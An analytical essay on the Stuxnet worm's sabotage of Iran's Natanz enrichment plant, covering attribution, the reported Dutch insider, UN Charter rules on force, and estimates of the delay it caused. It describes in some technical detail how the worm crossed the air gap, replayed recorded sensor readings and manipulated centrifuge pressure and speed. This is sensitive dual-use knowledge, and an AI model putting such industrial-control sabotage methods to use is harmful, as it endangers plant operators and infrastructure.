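# Stuxnet as covert preventive sabotage and the threshold of the use of force

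## The operation against Natanz and the rules on force

Stuxnet is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In the late 2000s it damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in central Iran. A small antivirus company in Belarus found it in June 2010. Journalists have since traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. In strategists' terms, it was covert sabotage because its sponsors hid their role and made an adversary's equipment fail without seizing territory or fighting its forces. It was also preventive because Iran had no bomb and the aim was to slow a capability that might become dangerous later.

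International lawyers have argued about the case ever since. The United Nations Charter, written in 1945 without software in mind, forbids states to use force against one another. More recently, writers on AI strategy have taken Stuxnet as the nearest precedent for secretly disrupting a rival state's AI project. Both debates depend on what happened at Natanz and how well outsiders know it.

### The plant and its machinery

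Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is the lighter uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb typically needs around 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a tall, thin rotor at supersonic speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and gas with slightly more uranium-235 collects nearer the middle. One machine achieves very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage feeds the next. Iran built its first-generation centrifuges, the IR-1, into cascades of 164.

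Natanz caused alarm because the same cascades can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and enriching uranium to reactor grade is already most of the work of reaching weapons grade. An Iranian opposition group exposed the site in 2002. When the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in February 2003, he found 160 centrifuges ready and another 1,000 under construction. Iran suspended enrichment during talks with European governments, then broke the agency's seals in January 2006 and started again. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad took reporters round the plant and spoke of 50,000 centrifuges.

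Iran said it wanted fuel for civilian power, but officials in Washington doubted this because its only power reactor ran on Russian fuel, according to David Sanger of the *New York Times*. The officials feared a stockpile that Iran could enrich further whenever its leaders chose to. Israel was considering an air strike, and the Americans hoped that a joint secret programme would persuade the Israelis to hold off. Sanger's article of 1 June 2012 is the main public account of the operation, and *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints long extracts from it as a teaching case for law students.

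Industrial controllers, or programmable logic controllers, are small, rugged computers that read sensors, open valves and set the speed of motors. Those at Natanz were made by the German company Siemens. Engineers write a controller's instructions on an ordinary Windows computer and load them onto the controller, so anyone who can alter the instructions can run the machines. The plant's computers were air-gapped, meaning they had no connection to the internet, so malware could reach them only if somebody brought it in on a memory stick, a laptop or new equipment.

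### From Olympic Games to discovery

Sanger dates the start of the programme, code-named Olympic Games, to 2006, when President George W. Bush had few good options. His European allies disagreed about what sanctions would cost them, and after the false claims about Iraq's weapons he had little credibility to accuse another country. General James Cartwright, who had set up a small cyber unit inside US Strategic Command, joined intelligence officials in proposing that the United States attack the plant through its controllers.

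According to D'Ascanio's extracts, the first step was a beacon, a bit of code that would map how the computers at Natanz ran the centrifuges. The US National Security Agency and a secret Israeli unit then wrote the worm. They tested it on borrowed centrifuges that Libya had obtained from the Pakistani supply ring and surrendered when it gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The operation's managers spread the tests over several national laboratories so that even trusted staff would not work out the purpose.

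The technical work may have begun before 2006. Symantec, an American security company, found a version of the worm that attackers had used in November 2007 and that showed signs of development as far back as 2005. Stuxnet may not have been the first attempt at this kind of sabotage. In April 2026 SecurityWeek reported on "Fast16", older malware that tampered with the results of high-precision calculation software.

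According to Sanger, the first attacks were small, and centrifuges began spinning out of control in 2008 while the control room showed normal readings. Sanger (2012) told an interviewer in *Obama's 'Secret Wars' Against America's Threats* that for the first couple of years the Iranians knew only that their machines were failing. Days before he left office in January 2009, Bush urged Barack Obama to preserve the programme, and Obama preserved and expanded it. New variants of the worm followed in June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010.

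On 17 June 2010 Sergey Ulasen of the Belarusian company VirusBlokAda identified the worm. A post by the journalist Brian Krebs on 15 July made it widely known, and by the end of September Symantec had counted more than 100,000 infected computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran.

The usual account of how the worm got loose is uncertain. Sanger's sources blamed a programming error. They said the worm jumped to an engineer's computer inside the plant and did not detect that it had left Natanz when the engineer later went online elsewhere. One briefer told Obama that the Israelis had probably modified the code. ProPublica's summary of the account quotes Vice President Joe Biden as responding, "It's got to be the Israelis." Symantec's analysts, however, traced the infections they studied to five organisations in Iran, which suggests that the worm was moving towards the plant through firms around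 it. If so, the spread can be explained without an escape from Natanz.

Sanger's date for the centrifuge losses is also questionable. He writes that Obama ordered the attacks to continue after the exposure, and that a new version brought down just under 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 working centrifuges soon afterwards. But the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, concluded in December 2010 that Iran had removed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, months before Ulasen found anything. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, also said the virus had arrived well over a year before November 2010. Perhaps Sanger's sources misremembered the order of events, or he compressed it. Either way, the details should be treated with some care, since so much else in the public story comes from the same people.

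### The evidence of authorship

The best evidence comes from anonymous participants. Sanger wrote that he had spoken to people in the programme, and he described meetings in the White House Situation Room as they saw them. On the day the story was published, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith (2012) noted in *Sanger Attributes Stuxnet to United States and Israel* that it relied on unattributed interviews with American, and perhaps Israeli, officials. He still thought the newspaper had credibly attributed the attack.

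Within days, Ellen Nakashima and Joby Warrick of the *Washington Post* reached the same conclusion, citing officials who said that the United States and Israel had created the worm together and that Obama had given secret orders. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) reproduces the opening of their report. In January 2011, the *Times* had already described tests of the worm on centrifuges of the Pakistani P-1 type at Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex. RANE's *The U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Alliance* (2011), an analysis by a risk consultancy, judged that this information seemed to come from a number of American and Israeli officials.

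The sourcing is close to first-hand, and there is more than one source. But the sources are anonymous, and the two newspapers may have talked to some of the same people. It was also an election year, so officials had reason to show the president acting firmly against Iran.

People have said much less under their own names. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, told Sanger that Stuxnet was the first major cyberattack to cause physical destruction and that "Somebody crossed the Rubicon", without saying who. Gary Samore, a White House adviser on weapons of mass destruction, said on American television in May 2011 that he was glad the Iranians were having trouble with their centrifuges, and that the United States and its allies were doing what they could to complicate matters. Ahmadinejad confirmed in 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. His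 statement is the victim's confirmation of the attack, but it doesn't establish who carried it out.

The American government's conduct after the leak is fairly good indirect evidence that the leaked account was true, since prosecutors would have had little reason to pursue a leak case over an invented story. The Justice Department investigated Cartwright as a suspected source. By March 2015 the case had stalled, reportedly because a trial might force the government to confirm the operation. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, and Obama pardoned him the following January.

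Anyone can also examine the worm's code. The first investigators reached no conclusion about who wrote it, though the Russian company Kaspersky thought that only a state could have supported the work. In 2015 Kaspersky found that two of the worm's methods of breaking into Windows had appeared earlier in malware from a team it called the Equation Group, and concluded that the two sets of developers were either the same or working closely together. Many researchers identify the Equation Group with the National Security Agency. This is the most direct physical evidence available, but it links Stuxnet to other malware, and attributing it to a government is still an inference.

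A historian can reasonably treat it as established that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet. A court would find that harder to conclude, because there is no admission and no named witness to the decision, so legal discussion of the case has to assume that the press accounts are right.

### The Dutch engineer

Three rounds of reporting suggest that an agent of the AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence service, got the malware across the air gap. In the first, in late August 2008, the newspaper *De Telegraaf* reported that the AIVD had been running a top-secret operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's weapons industry, and had recalled an agent because it feared an impending attack. Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008) preserves the passage. Whatever its sources, the newspaper could not have shaped its story to fit Stuxnet, because nobody outside the operation had yet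 found the worm.

The second account dates from September 2019, when *Revealed* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reported for Yahoo News that the CIA and Israel's Mossad had asked the Dutch for help in 2004, and that the AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company. *De Volkskrant*, a Dutch daily, also ran the story. According to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), the Iranians distrusted the first front company, but the engineer got inside several times through a second. He collected details of the control systems, and around September 2007 he carried the virus in on a USB stick. Four Dutch and foreign intelligence sources confirmed the AIVD's role to *de Volkskrant*.

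In January 2024 Huib Modderkolk, who co-wrote the 2019 story, identified a different man as the insider. After two years of work and dozens of interviews, he named him in *de Volkskrant* as Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman who worked for a heavy-transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* compares the two versions and notes that Modderkolk and his co-author had earlier believed the mole was Iranian. The reported method also changed, from a USB stick to a water pump.

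Even summaries of this one investigation give different years for the installation. *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (Aksunger, 2024) and Cyber Daily give 2007, while NL Times' *Dutch man sabotaged Iranian nuclear program without Dutch government's knowledge* gives 2008. According to Cyber Daily, van Sabben grew nervous on a family visit to Iran at the end of 2008, wanted to leave after a day, and died two weeks later in an apparently accidental motorcycle crash. It reports that the CIA and Mossad then lost their access to the plant, which, if correct, might explain why the later variants had to spread by themselves.

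Specialists have disputed some of the details. The researcher Ralph Langner objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet," in a comment added to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian*. Electronics delivered with a pump might carry one, but that is a guess. Hayden would not confirm to *de Volkskrant* that a pump was used, saying the matter was still classified. The newspaper's figure of one to two billion dollars for developing the worm is hearsay, based on a remark by Hayden that it got from another source. The well-known malware researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted the figure, as did the security writer Graham Cluley in *Stuxnet*.

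It is also unclear how much the Dutch knew about the operation. DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) relays the newspaper's claim that neither the cabinet of the day nor parliament's intelligence committee had heard of van Sabben's role. Wouter Scherpenisse, a cybersecurity researcher interviewed in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, cautions that nobody can say with certainty that the AIVD took an active part. Van Sabben may not have known what he was installing. Scherpenisse finds it implausible that the service hid the operation from ministers. He reasons that its leaders either did not understand the operation, and so had nothing to report, or very probably told the minister.

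Several anonymous intelligence sources and a newspaper report that predates Stuxnet's discovery provide decent support for the claim that an AIVD agent helped the Americans and Israelis get into Natanz. The claims about the agent's name, the pump and the year deserve much less confidence.

The Dutch government has neither confirmed nor denied any of it. Interior minister Hugo de Jonge told the MP Van Nispen on 26 January 2024 that the law on secrecy barred him from commenting on "alleged" Dutch involvement (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)*, 2024). He did confirm that Iran's foreign ministry had put questions to the Netherlands in 2019. The parliamentary intelligence committee (CIVD) held an extra meeting with ministers on 18 January and then saw no reason to ask anything further, according to its report on its work in 2024, *Verslag van de commissie voor de Inlichtingen-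 en Veiligheidsdiensten over haar werkzaamheden*. Van Nispen had also asked whether the AIVD had committed an act of war, and De Jonge answered that the legal classification of any incident requires a careful assessment of all the circumstances.

### What the Charter forbids and permits

The UN Charter does not use the everyday phrase "act of war." Under Article 2(4), member states may not use force, or threaten to use it, against any state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter does not define force. At the founding conference in 1945, Brazil proposed extending the ban to economic coercion, but the other delegations voted the proposal down.

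The UN Charter allows two exceptions to its ban on force. First, the Security Council may authorise force under Article 42 once it has found a threat to international peace. It never authorised force against Iran during Operation Olympic Games. From 2006 it demanded that Iran suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions under Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force. Second, Article 51 preserves a state's inherent right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The defending state must report to the Council, and customary law requires its response to be necessary and proportionate.

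One article refers to the "use of force" and the other to an "armed attack", and much of the argument over Stuxnet comes from the difference between them. The International Court of Justice addressed that difference in 1986, when it ruled on Nicaragua's case against the United States over American support for the contra rebels. The Court held that paying the rebels was unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs but not a use of force, while arming and training them was a use of force. It also held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, and it distinguished these from lesser uses by their "scale and effects". The United States had claimed to be defending El Salvador, but the Court rejected that claim because supplying weapons to rebels there did not amount to an armed attack by Nicaragua.

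On the prevailing view, how a state may respond to another state's hostile act depends on the act's severity.

| Category | What it covers | What the victim state may do |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of sovereignty | Acting on another state's territory, or interfering with its government functions, without consent. Some governments, including the British, deny that this is a separate rule for cyber operations. | Protest, demand reparation, take countermeasures |
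| Prohibited intervention | Coercing a state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself, with or without force | The same |
| Use of force | Conduct that Article 2(4) forbids unless an exception applies | The same, and complain to the Security Council, but not answer with force |
| Armed attack | The gravest uses of force | Use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence |

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that an injured state takes to make the wrongdoer comply with the law. It may not involve force. No general rule of international law forbids spying as such, and the beacon that mapped the computers at Natanz might on its own have counted only as spying.

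The UN Charter governs whether Stuxnet's sponsors could lawfully strike in the first place. The Tallinn Manual is a non-binding restatement of the law on cyber operations by independent experts, who agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack. International humanitarian law is a separate body of law that governs how the parties behave once an armed conflict exists. Its definition of "attack" is unrelated to Article 51, and D'Ascanio asks students whether that law applied to Stuxnet at all.

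## How the sabotage worked and how much delay it caused

Most of what outsiders know about how the worm worked comes from people who took its code apart. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (February 2011 version) traces the code's path from an infected Windows computer to the motor of a centrifuge. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) compared the code with photographs of the plant to work out what the attackers were trying to break. He describes two separate attacks, one on gas pressure and one on rotor speed. The code doesn't show how many centrifuges broke. The best evidence for that is the inspectors' count of centrifuges, which analysts interpret in very different ways.

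### Past the air gap

Symantec's analysts used the worm's features to reconstruct how it got into the plant, but they called their account speculation. In their scenario, the attackers infected the computer of a contractor or an insider, possibly without that person's knowledge and probably with a removable drive. The worm then copied itself across the local network in search of a computer running Step 7, the Siemens software for programming controllers. If that computer was not on a network, the worm would reach it on a memory stick.

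By 2010 the worm spread by exploiting four flaws in Windows that Microsoft had not yet fixed. It also carried drivers signed with certificates from the hardware makers Realtek and JMicron, so Windows treated the drivers as legitimate. The two companies were located close together, and Symantec thought someone might have entered their premises and stolen the certificates. The target computer was unlikely to have internet access, so the developers put everything the sabotage needed into the worm itself.

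The 2007 version was far more limited, travelling only inside Step 7 project files, so somebody had to install it on an engineer's computer or hand the engineer an infected file. Langner infers that by 2009 the attackers had lost their direct access, or that contractors they could not reach maintained the motor drives. A loss of access would fit the report that the CIA and Mossad could no longer get into the plant after van Sabben's death.

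Langner also rejects the story that a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz. An infected controller held only the sabotage code, not the code that infects Windows, so a laptop plugged into it could not have picked up the worm. He thinks contractors carried it to their other clients, whose own contractors then spread it further.

### Recognising the plant

On a computer with Step 7, the worm replaced the software library that passes messages between the computer and the controller. The worm's version forwarded 93 of the library's 109 functions untouched and intercepted the other 16, including those for reading and writing the controller's code. The worm could therefore add its own instructions and hide them when an engineer viewed the controller's code.

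Next the worm checked the hardware. Symantec found that the speed attack required a particular Siemens controller, a particular communications card and at least 33 frequency converters (power supplies that set a motor's speed) made by Vacon in Finland, Fararo Paya in Tehran, or both. The code then waited until it had counted enough readings from motors running between 807 and 1,210 hertz (cycles per second), which took about 13 days at the fastest. If a factory failed these tests, the worm might still be on its office computers but would not interfere with its machinery.

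These conditions point to the IR-1 centrifuge. David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security had learned in 2008, before the worm became known, that the machine's design frequency was 1,064 hertz, and the code contains the same number. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) nevertheless found no confirmation that Natanz used converters from the two makers. Iran had not told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) which converters it used, so if the attackers were targeting Natanz, they knew details about the plant that the inspectors did not.

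### The attack on pressure

The IR-1 was an obsolete design that broke often, and Iran made up for this by using many of them. It also built an unusual protection system, in which each centrifuge had three fast valves that could cut it off from the pipes when it began to vibrate. Technicians could then replace it while the rest of the cascade kept running. If too many machines in one stage were cut off, the gas pressure in the others rose, so Iran gave each stage an exhaust valve to release the excess gas.

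The 2007 version turned this system against the centrifuges. It infected a larger type of Siemens controller, which at Natanz ran the valves and sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 machines. Langner describes the sequence:

1. When a rare combination of operating conditions occurred, the code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop. Operators and alarm software saw only the recording.
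2. It shut the valves on the first two and last two stages of each cascade. Gas could still enter, but could not leave.
3. It cut off more machines in the other stages, sparing the stage where gas came in. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it isolated 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade.
4. It kept the exhaust valves closed, probably by falsifying the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that high pressure registered as normal.

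The pressure in the remaining machines then rose and put more stress on their rotors. The code monitored the machines closely and stopped before the pressure reached about 100 millibars, a tenth of atmospheric pressure, when uranium hexafluoride turns solid at room temperature. Solidification would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. Langner concludes that the attackers wanted to wear rotors out early, so that many would break some time after the attack.

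Symantec at first misjudged the valve attack because the later versions of the worm contained only a disabled copy with a function missing. The *Dossier* calls it unfinished. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at Symantec later found the attack in the 2007 version and judged in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it would have caused serious damage.

### The attack on speed

The version that appeared in June 2009 was much simpler. After the count of about 13 days and another two hours' wait, it sent commands to speed the motors up to 1,410 hertz, or 84,600 revolutions a minute, compared with the normal 63,000. Fifteen minutes later it let normal operation resume. About 27 days after that, it sent commands to slow the motors to 2 hertz, or 120 revolutions a minute, and then bring them back up to 1,064 hertz, which took 50 minutes in all. It kept alternating the two sequences about every 27 days.

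At 1,410 hertz, the wall of an IR-1 rotor would move at 443 metres a second, about as fast as its aluminium can bear. But Albright and colleagues found that the worm raised the speed by only 0.3525 hertz each second, or 317 hertz in fifteen minutes. A centrifuge that started at 1,007 hertz, where Iran often ran them, would reach 1,324 hertz, and one that started at 1,064 would reach 1,381. The rotor might still break, because those speeds may lie beyond a resonance, a speed at which a rotor's own vibration builds up. Slowing down carries the same danger, since the IR-1 normally spins faster than several of its resonances and has to pass back through them. However, they doubted that the motors would slow by even 200 hertz in the time allowed. Langner, too, thinks many machines probably survived the first run.

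Stuxnet replayed recorded readings only during the pressure attack, according to Langner, who helped to uncover the replay in 2010. Popular accounts usually place the replay in the speed attack, when the rotors sped up and slowed down. In that attack, the worm suspended the controller's normal program. Any display that read from the controller's memory would have kept showing the last speed stored there, and nobody would have found this odd because rotor speed hardly ever changes. A technician without ear protection might have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down. The only version known to have existed in 2008 acted on pressure, so Sanger's description of centrifuges "spinning out of control" that year is probably loose.

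### What the inspectors counted

The IAEA reported every quarter on how many centrifuges Iran had installed and how many it was feeding with uranium gas. The counts below come from the IAEA (2009) for February 2009, Albright and colleagues for August, and a later IAEA (2009) report for November. The January 2010 counts come from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program*. The last two rows come from the IAEA (2010) report of September and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010), published in November. Where a source counts cascades, the table converts them to centrifuges at 164 per cascade.

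| Date | Centrifuges installed | Centrifuges being fed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | 5,537 | 3,936 |
| 12 August 2009 | about 8,300 | 4,592 |
| 2 November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 |
| 29 January 2010 | 6,724 | 3,772 |
| 28 August 2010 | 8,856 | 3,772 |
| 5 November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 |

Between November 2009 and the end of January 2010, the number of installed centrifuges fell by 1,968. Almost all of the drop was in module A26, a group of 18 cascades. Iran had been enriching in twelve of them in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. At the end of January six were still enriching, and Iran had disconnected centrifuges in eleven of the other twelve.

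The plant's output rose despite the sabotage. The IAEA verified that the plant had made 839 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride between startup and 17 November 2008. The total reached 1,808 kilograms by the agency's next inventory, on 22 November 2009, and 3,135 by 17 October 2010 (IAEA 2011). Average production therefore rose by just over half, from about 80 kilograms a month in the first interval to 123 in the second, with roughly the same number of working machines or fewer. Iran's own estimate for the following months, also reported by the IAEA (2011), works out at about 129 kilograms a month. The verified totals are more reliable because Iran's logbooks tend to overstate production, as the Federation of American Scientists has explained.

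### Did the worm break a thousand centrifuges?

Albright's institute estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. The IR-1 often broke even without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA cited failure rates of up to ten per cent a year, or about 870 of 8,692 machines, but module A26 seems to have lost more than that within a few months. The institute considered a bad batch of parts, but this would not explain why the machines ran for months before failing. The timing is also consistent with Stuxnet, which attackers released in Iran in June 2009 and which may have needed months to reach the controllers.

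The figure of 1,000 is reasonable as a count of machines removed. Warrick (2011) reports in *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* that UN officials watched through surveillance cameras as Iran dismantled more than a tenth of about 9,000 centrifuges and then brought in hundreds of new ones. The installed count fell by 1,968, about twice as many, but Iran may have disconnected undamaged machines to inspect them. The estimate of 1,000 could also be too low, since technicians may have replaced broken machines in other cascades before anyone counted them.

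The cause of the 2009 troubles is harder to establish. Langner notes that no outsider knows how many controllers the worm infected, and that the troubles could in theory have had another cause. In December 2010 Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation and listed the open questions. By October 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) stated as fact that the malware had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

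Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, considers the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She argued from the IAEA's inventories that the plant's performance had improved year on year, including the period when the worm was supposedly damaging it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes her as saying that growth might have been faster without the attack, but that "there was no setback during that period." She also said that the attack may have benefited Iran, because it taught the Iranians to protect their plants better, which would make another such attack harder, and persuaded other governments that the programme was in trouble, so that Iran could carry on quietly.

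Albright's institute had seen the same rise in output and thought it might be masking the damage. Its report noted that production was still far below what the machines were designed for, and that Iran used more feed gas for each kilogram of product between February and August 2010. Over the whole interval between inventories, however, the plant made 9.8 kilograms of product from every 100 kilograms of feed, compared with 8.6 up to November 2009. So it's hard to find lasting harm to efficiency in the figures.

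Barzashka is right that there was no setback in the sense of falling output. But even with output rising, the worm caused a delay if Iran would have produced more without it. Module A26 went from twelve working cascades to six in the second half of 2009, just when Iran was adding machines elsewhere. Something was holding the module back, and the worm is a good candidate. The benefits to Iran are more speculative. Better security is plausible, but showing that foreign governments relaxed would take evidence about their decisions, not just centrifuge counts.

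### How long a delay?

A rough calculation shows how much delay the loss of 1,000 centrifuges could have caused. They made up 11.5 per cent of the 8,692 installed in November 2009. Over the next eleven months about 3,850 working machines produced 123 kilograms a month, or 32 grams each. A thousand more would therefore have added 32 kilograms a month. How much Iran lost depends on how quickly it replaced them:

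| | Replaced evenly over six months | None replaced for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines missing on average | 500 | 1,000 |
| Output forgone | 96 kg | 384 kg |
| Time to make it up at 123 kg a month | just over three weeks | about three months |

Warrick's report supports the faster replacement. The slower one has some support too, because six cascades in A26 were still neither enriching nor under vacuum in August 2010. Even three weeks may overstate the delay, since the calculation assumes that every lost machine would have been enriching, and Iran seems to have already stopped feeding the cascades it disconnected. If the worm destroyed all 1,968 machines missing from the January count, the delay with slower replacement would be about six months.

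Officials' claims in the press put the delay at one to three years, and Sanger reported an internal estimate of eighteen months to two years. Langner estimated two years, and Kaspersky suggested that the worm might have set Iran back five years or more. No plausible count of broken centrifuges would account for a delay as long as any of these.

A longer delay is possible if the worm also kept sound machines out of use. In November 2009 Iran had more than 4,700 installed centrifuges that it was not feeding. Had all of them worked for a year at the average rate, they would have made about 1,800 kilograms, or fifteen months' worth of actual production. The worm could have kept them idle if unexplained failures left the engineers afraid to start new cascades, and Langner thinks the attackers meant to make Iran's control systems seem beyond its engineers' understanding. But Iran already had 1,601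 idle machines in February 2009, before the speed attack existed, and Langner believes it was in no hurry to build up a stockpile. The worm can hardly account for all the idle machines, so the best-supported estimate is a delay of weeks to a few months. An estimate of more than a year would need evidence that nobody has published.

The estimate leaves out any second round of losses, but the counts show no comparable drop after the variants of March and April 2010, even though these spread much more widely. Iran briefly stopped all enrichment in November 2010, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, wondered whether the worm was responsible. Iran gave no reason, though it may have been clearing Stuxnet from its computers. Whatever the cause, it was feeding 31 cascades by 20 February 2011.

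Jon Lindsay, a political scientist then at the University of Toronto, similarly wrote that Stuxnet at best caused "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself," in a passage quoted in a Cato Institute commentary. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the same commentary.

### What it took, and who could do it again

Writing the code was probably a small part of the work. Symantec guessed that it took five to ten core developers about six months, or at most five person-years, not counting testers and managers. Testing took much more work. Langner argues that the attackers must have had a complete, working cascade of IR-1s filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently to changes in pressure and speed. Very few organisations could build such a cascade. The attackers also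 needed detailed intelligence, down to the numbering of individual pressure sensors, and people who could get the code into the plant. Nuclear engineers, control-system programmers, Windows specialists and spies had to work together in secret for years.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay used the case to argue that cyberattacks with precise physical effects slightly increase the advantage of states that are already powerful, because such attacks are so complicated. Many writers had claimed that cyberattack would favour weak states, since software is cheap and an attacker can stay anonymous.

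Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University concluded in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that Stuxnet very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran to defend itself and recover. She argued that the main expense in such operations is organisational, because an attacker needs skilled people who can manage complicated technology well. She also estimated that each side saw the stakes as roughly a hundred times greater than its costs. The expense therefore probably didn't decide the matter for either government, and a rich state that badly wants to slow a rival may well pay a great deal for a delay of a few months.

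Langner is less reassuring about imitators. He agrees that the attack on Natanz needed a state's resources, but thinks an attacker who doesn't care about precision or secrecy could damage ordinary industrial plants with far fewer resources. At the controller level, Stuxnet used legitimate features of Siemens products, which Siemens can't patch overnight as it would a bug. Anyone can now study the techniques. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* quotes his prediction that programmers will package them into tools that people with much less skill can use.

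His warning and Lindsay's argument are compatible because they concern different targets. A criminal group might copy Stuxnet's methods to shut down a poorly defended factory. Secretly wearing out the machines in a guarded plant for months is much harder, and a copy of the old code would help very little. The pressure attack depended on the exact layout of a cascade, and Langner notes that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages, which would have made that attack useless. By February 2011 Iran had enlarged twelve cascades from 164 machines to 174. Repeating the operation would have required learning the new layout and testing the code on it again.

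## What secrecy achieved and what it cost

The sponsors of Stuxnet wanted the Iranians to mistake the damage for ordinary breakdowns, and they wanted nobody to be able to prove who had sent the code if anyone found it.

US law calls an operation covert when the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly", and the Defense Department calls an operation clandestine when the government conceals the act itself. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) uses both definitions to analyse Stuxnet. A commando raid that a president announces the next morning is clandestine but not covert, while a bombing that nobody claims is covert even though everyone knows it happened. Overt force, such as an acknowledged air strike, conceals neither the act nor the government's role.

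Espionage usually hides both, but a spy only wants to learn something and leaves the target's equipment working. In a computer network the difference can be small because, as Lewis writes for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, the access a spy needs could also be used to disrupt the system. At Natanz, a beacon spied on the plant and mapped it before the worm sabotaged it.

Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, note that hiding a cyberattack beforehand is close to a technical necessity, because a warned victim can repair the flaw, while claiming it afterwards is a political decision. They expect attackers to stay silent when an operation can succeed without the victim agreeing to anything, as with theft or physical disruption, because a claim would put future access at risk and gain nothing.

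### Why two presidents chose it

The first aim was to slow enrichment, and expectations were low. One participant told Sanger that the goal was to "throw a little sand in the gears" and buy time. The CIA had already spent years slipping faulty parts and designs into Iran's supply chain, and had rigged imported power supplies to blow up, but none of this had much effect.

Secret sabotage also looked safer than war. Vice President Dick Cheney urged Bush to consider air strikes, but the administration's reviews concluded strikes would inflame a region already at war and might not work. According to Fred Kaplan, cited by Vićić and colleagues, Defense Secretary Robert Gates persuaded Bush not to start a third war in a Muslim country while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continued. Obama later told aides that if the operation failed, there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy to work.

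Both presidents also had to consider that Israel might bomb Iran on its own. Several officials told Sanger that the only way to convince the Israelis that sabotage was working was to involve them in every part of it. This explains why the Americans shared such a closely held secret, though they also needed Israel's programmers and its intelligence about the plant.

Israel did not bomb Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025. Stuxnet may have helped postpone that attack, but Israel had other reasons to wait, including American opposition and the difficulty of reaching underground halls. The reported motive of heading off an Israeli attack is credible, but it is much harder to show that the sabotage changed an Israeli decision.

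Obama had another reason to stay silent after the attacks. He worried that if the United States admitted using cyberweapons, even in very limited circumstances, other governments, terrorists or hackers could use the admission to justify their own attacks.

### Making Iran doubt itself

One participant told Sanger that "the intent was that the failures should make [the Iranians] feel they were stupid," and by the attackers' account, it worked. When a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage, and they dismissed staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency heard that the Iranians had posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw, because they no longer trusted their instruments. The agency's cameras also showed them removing machines that had seemed to work well.

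These reports support the idea that the worm broke some centrifuges and kept undamaged ones out of use. But most of the reports come from people with an interest in calling the operation clever, and none gives the number of idle machines or how long they stood idle.

To maintain the disguise, the saboteurs also wore the machines out slowly. Another participant, quoted by Vićić and colleagues from the *Washington Post*, said the idea was "to string it out as long as possible".

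Vićić and colleagues argue that self-doubt can not only slow a project but also lead a government to abandon it. In their mathematical model, a government that already bears burdens such as sanctions for continuing will stop if success no longer seems likely enough to justify them. Hidden sabotage makes success seem less likely.

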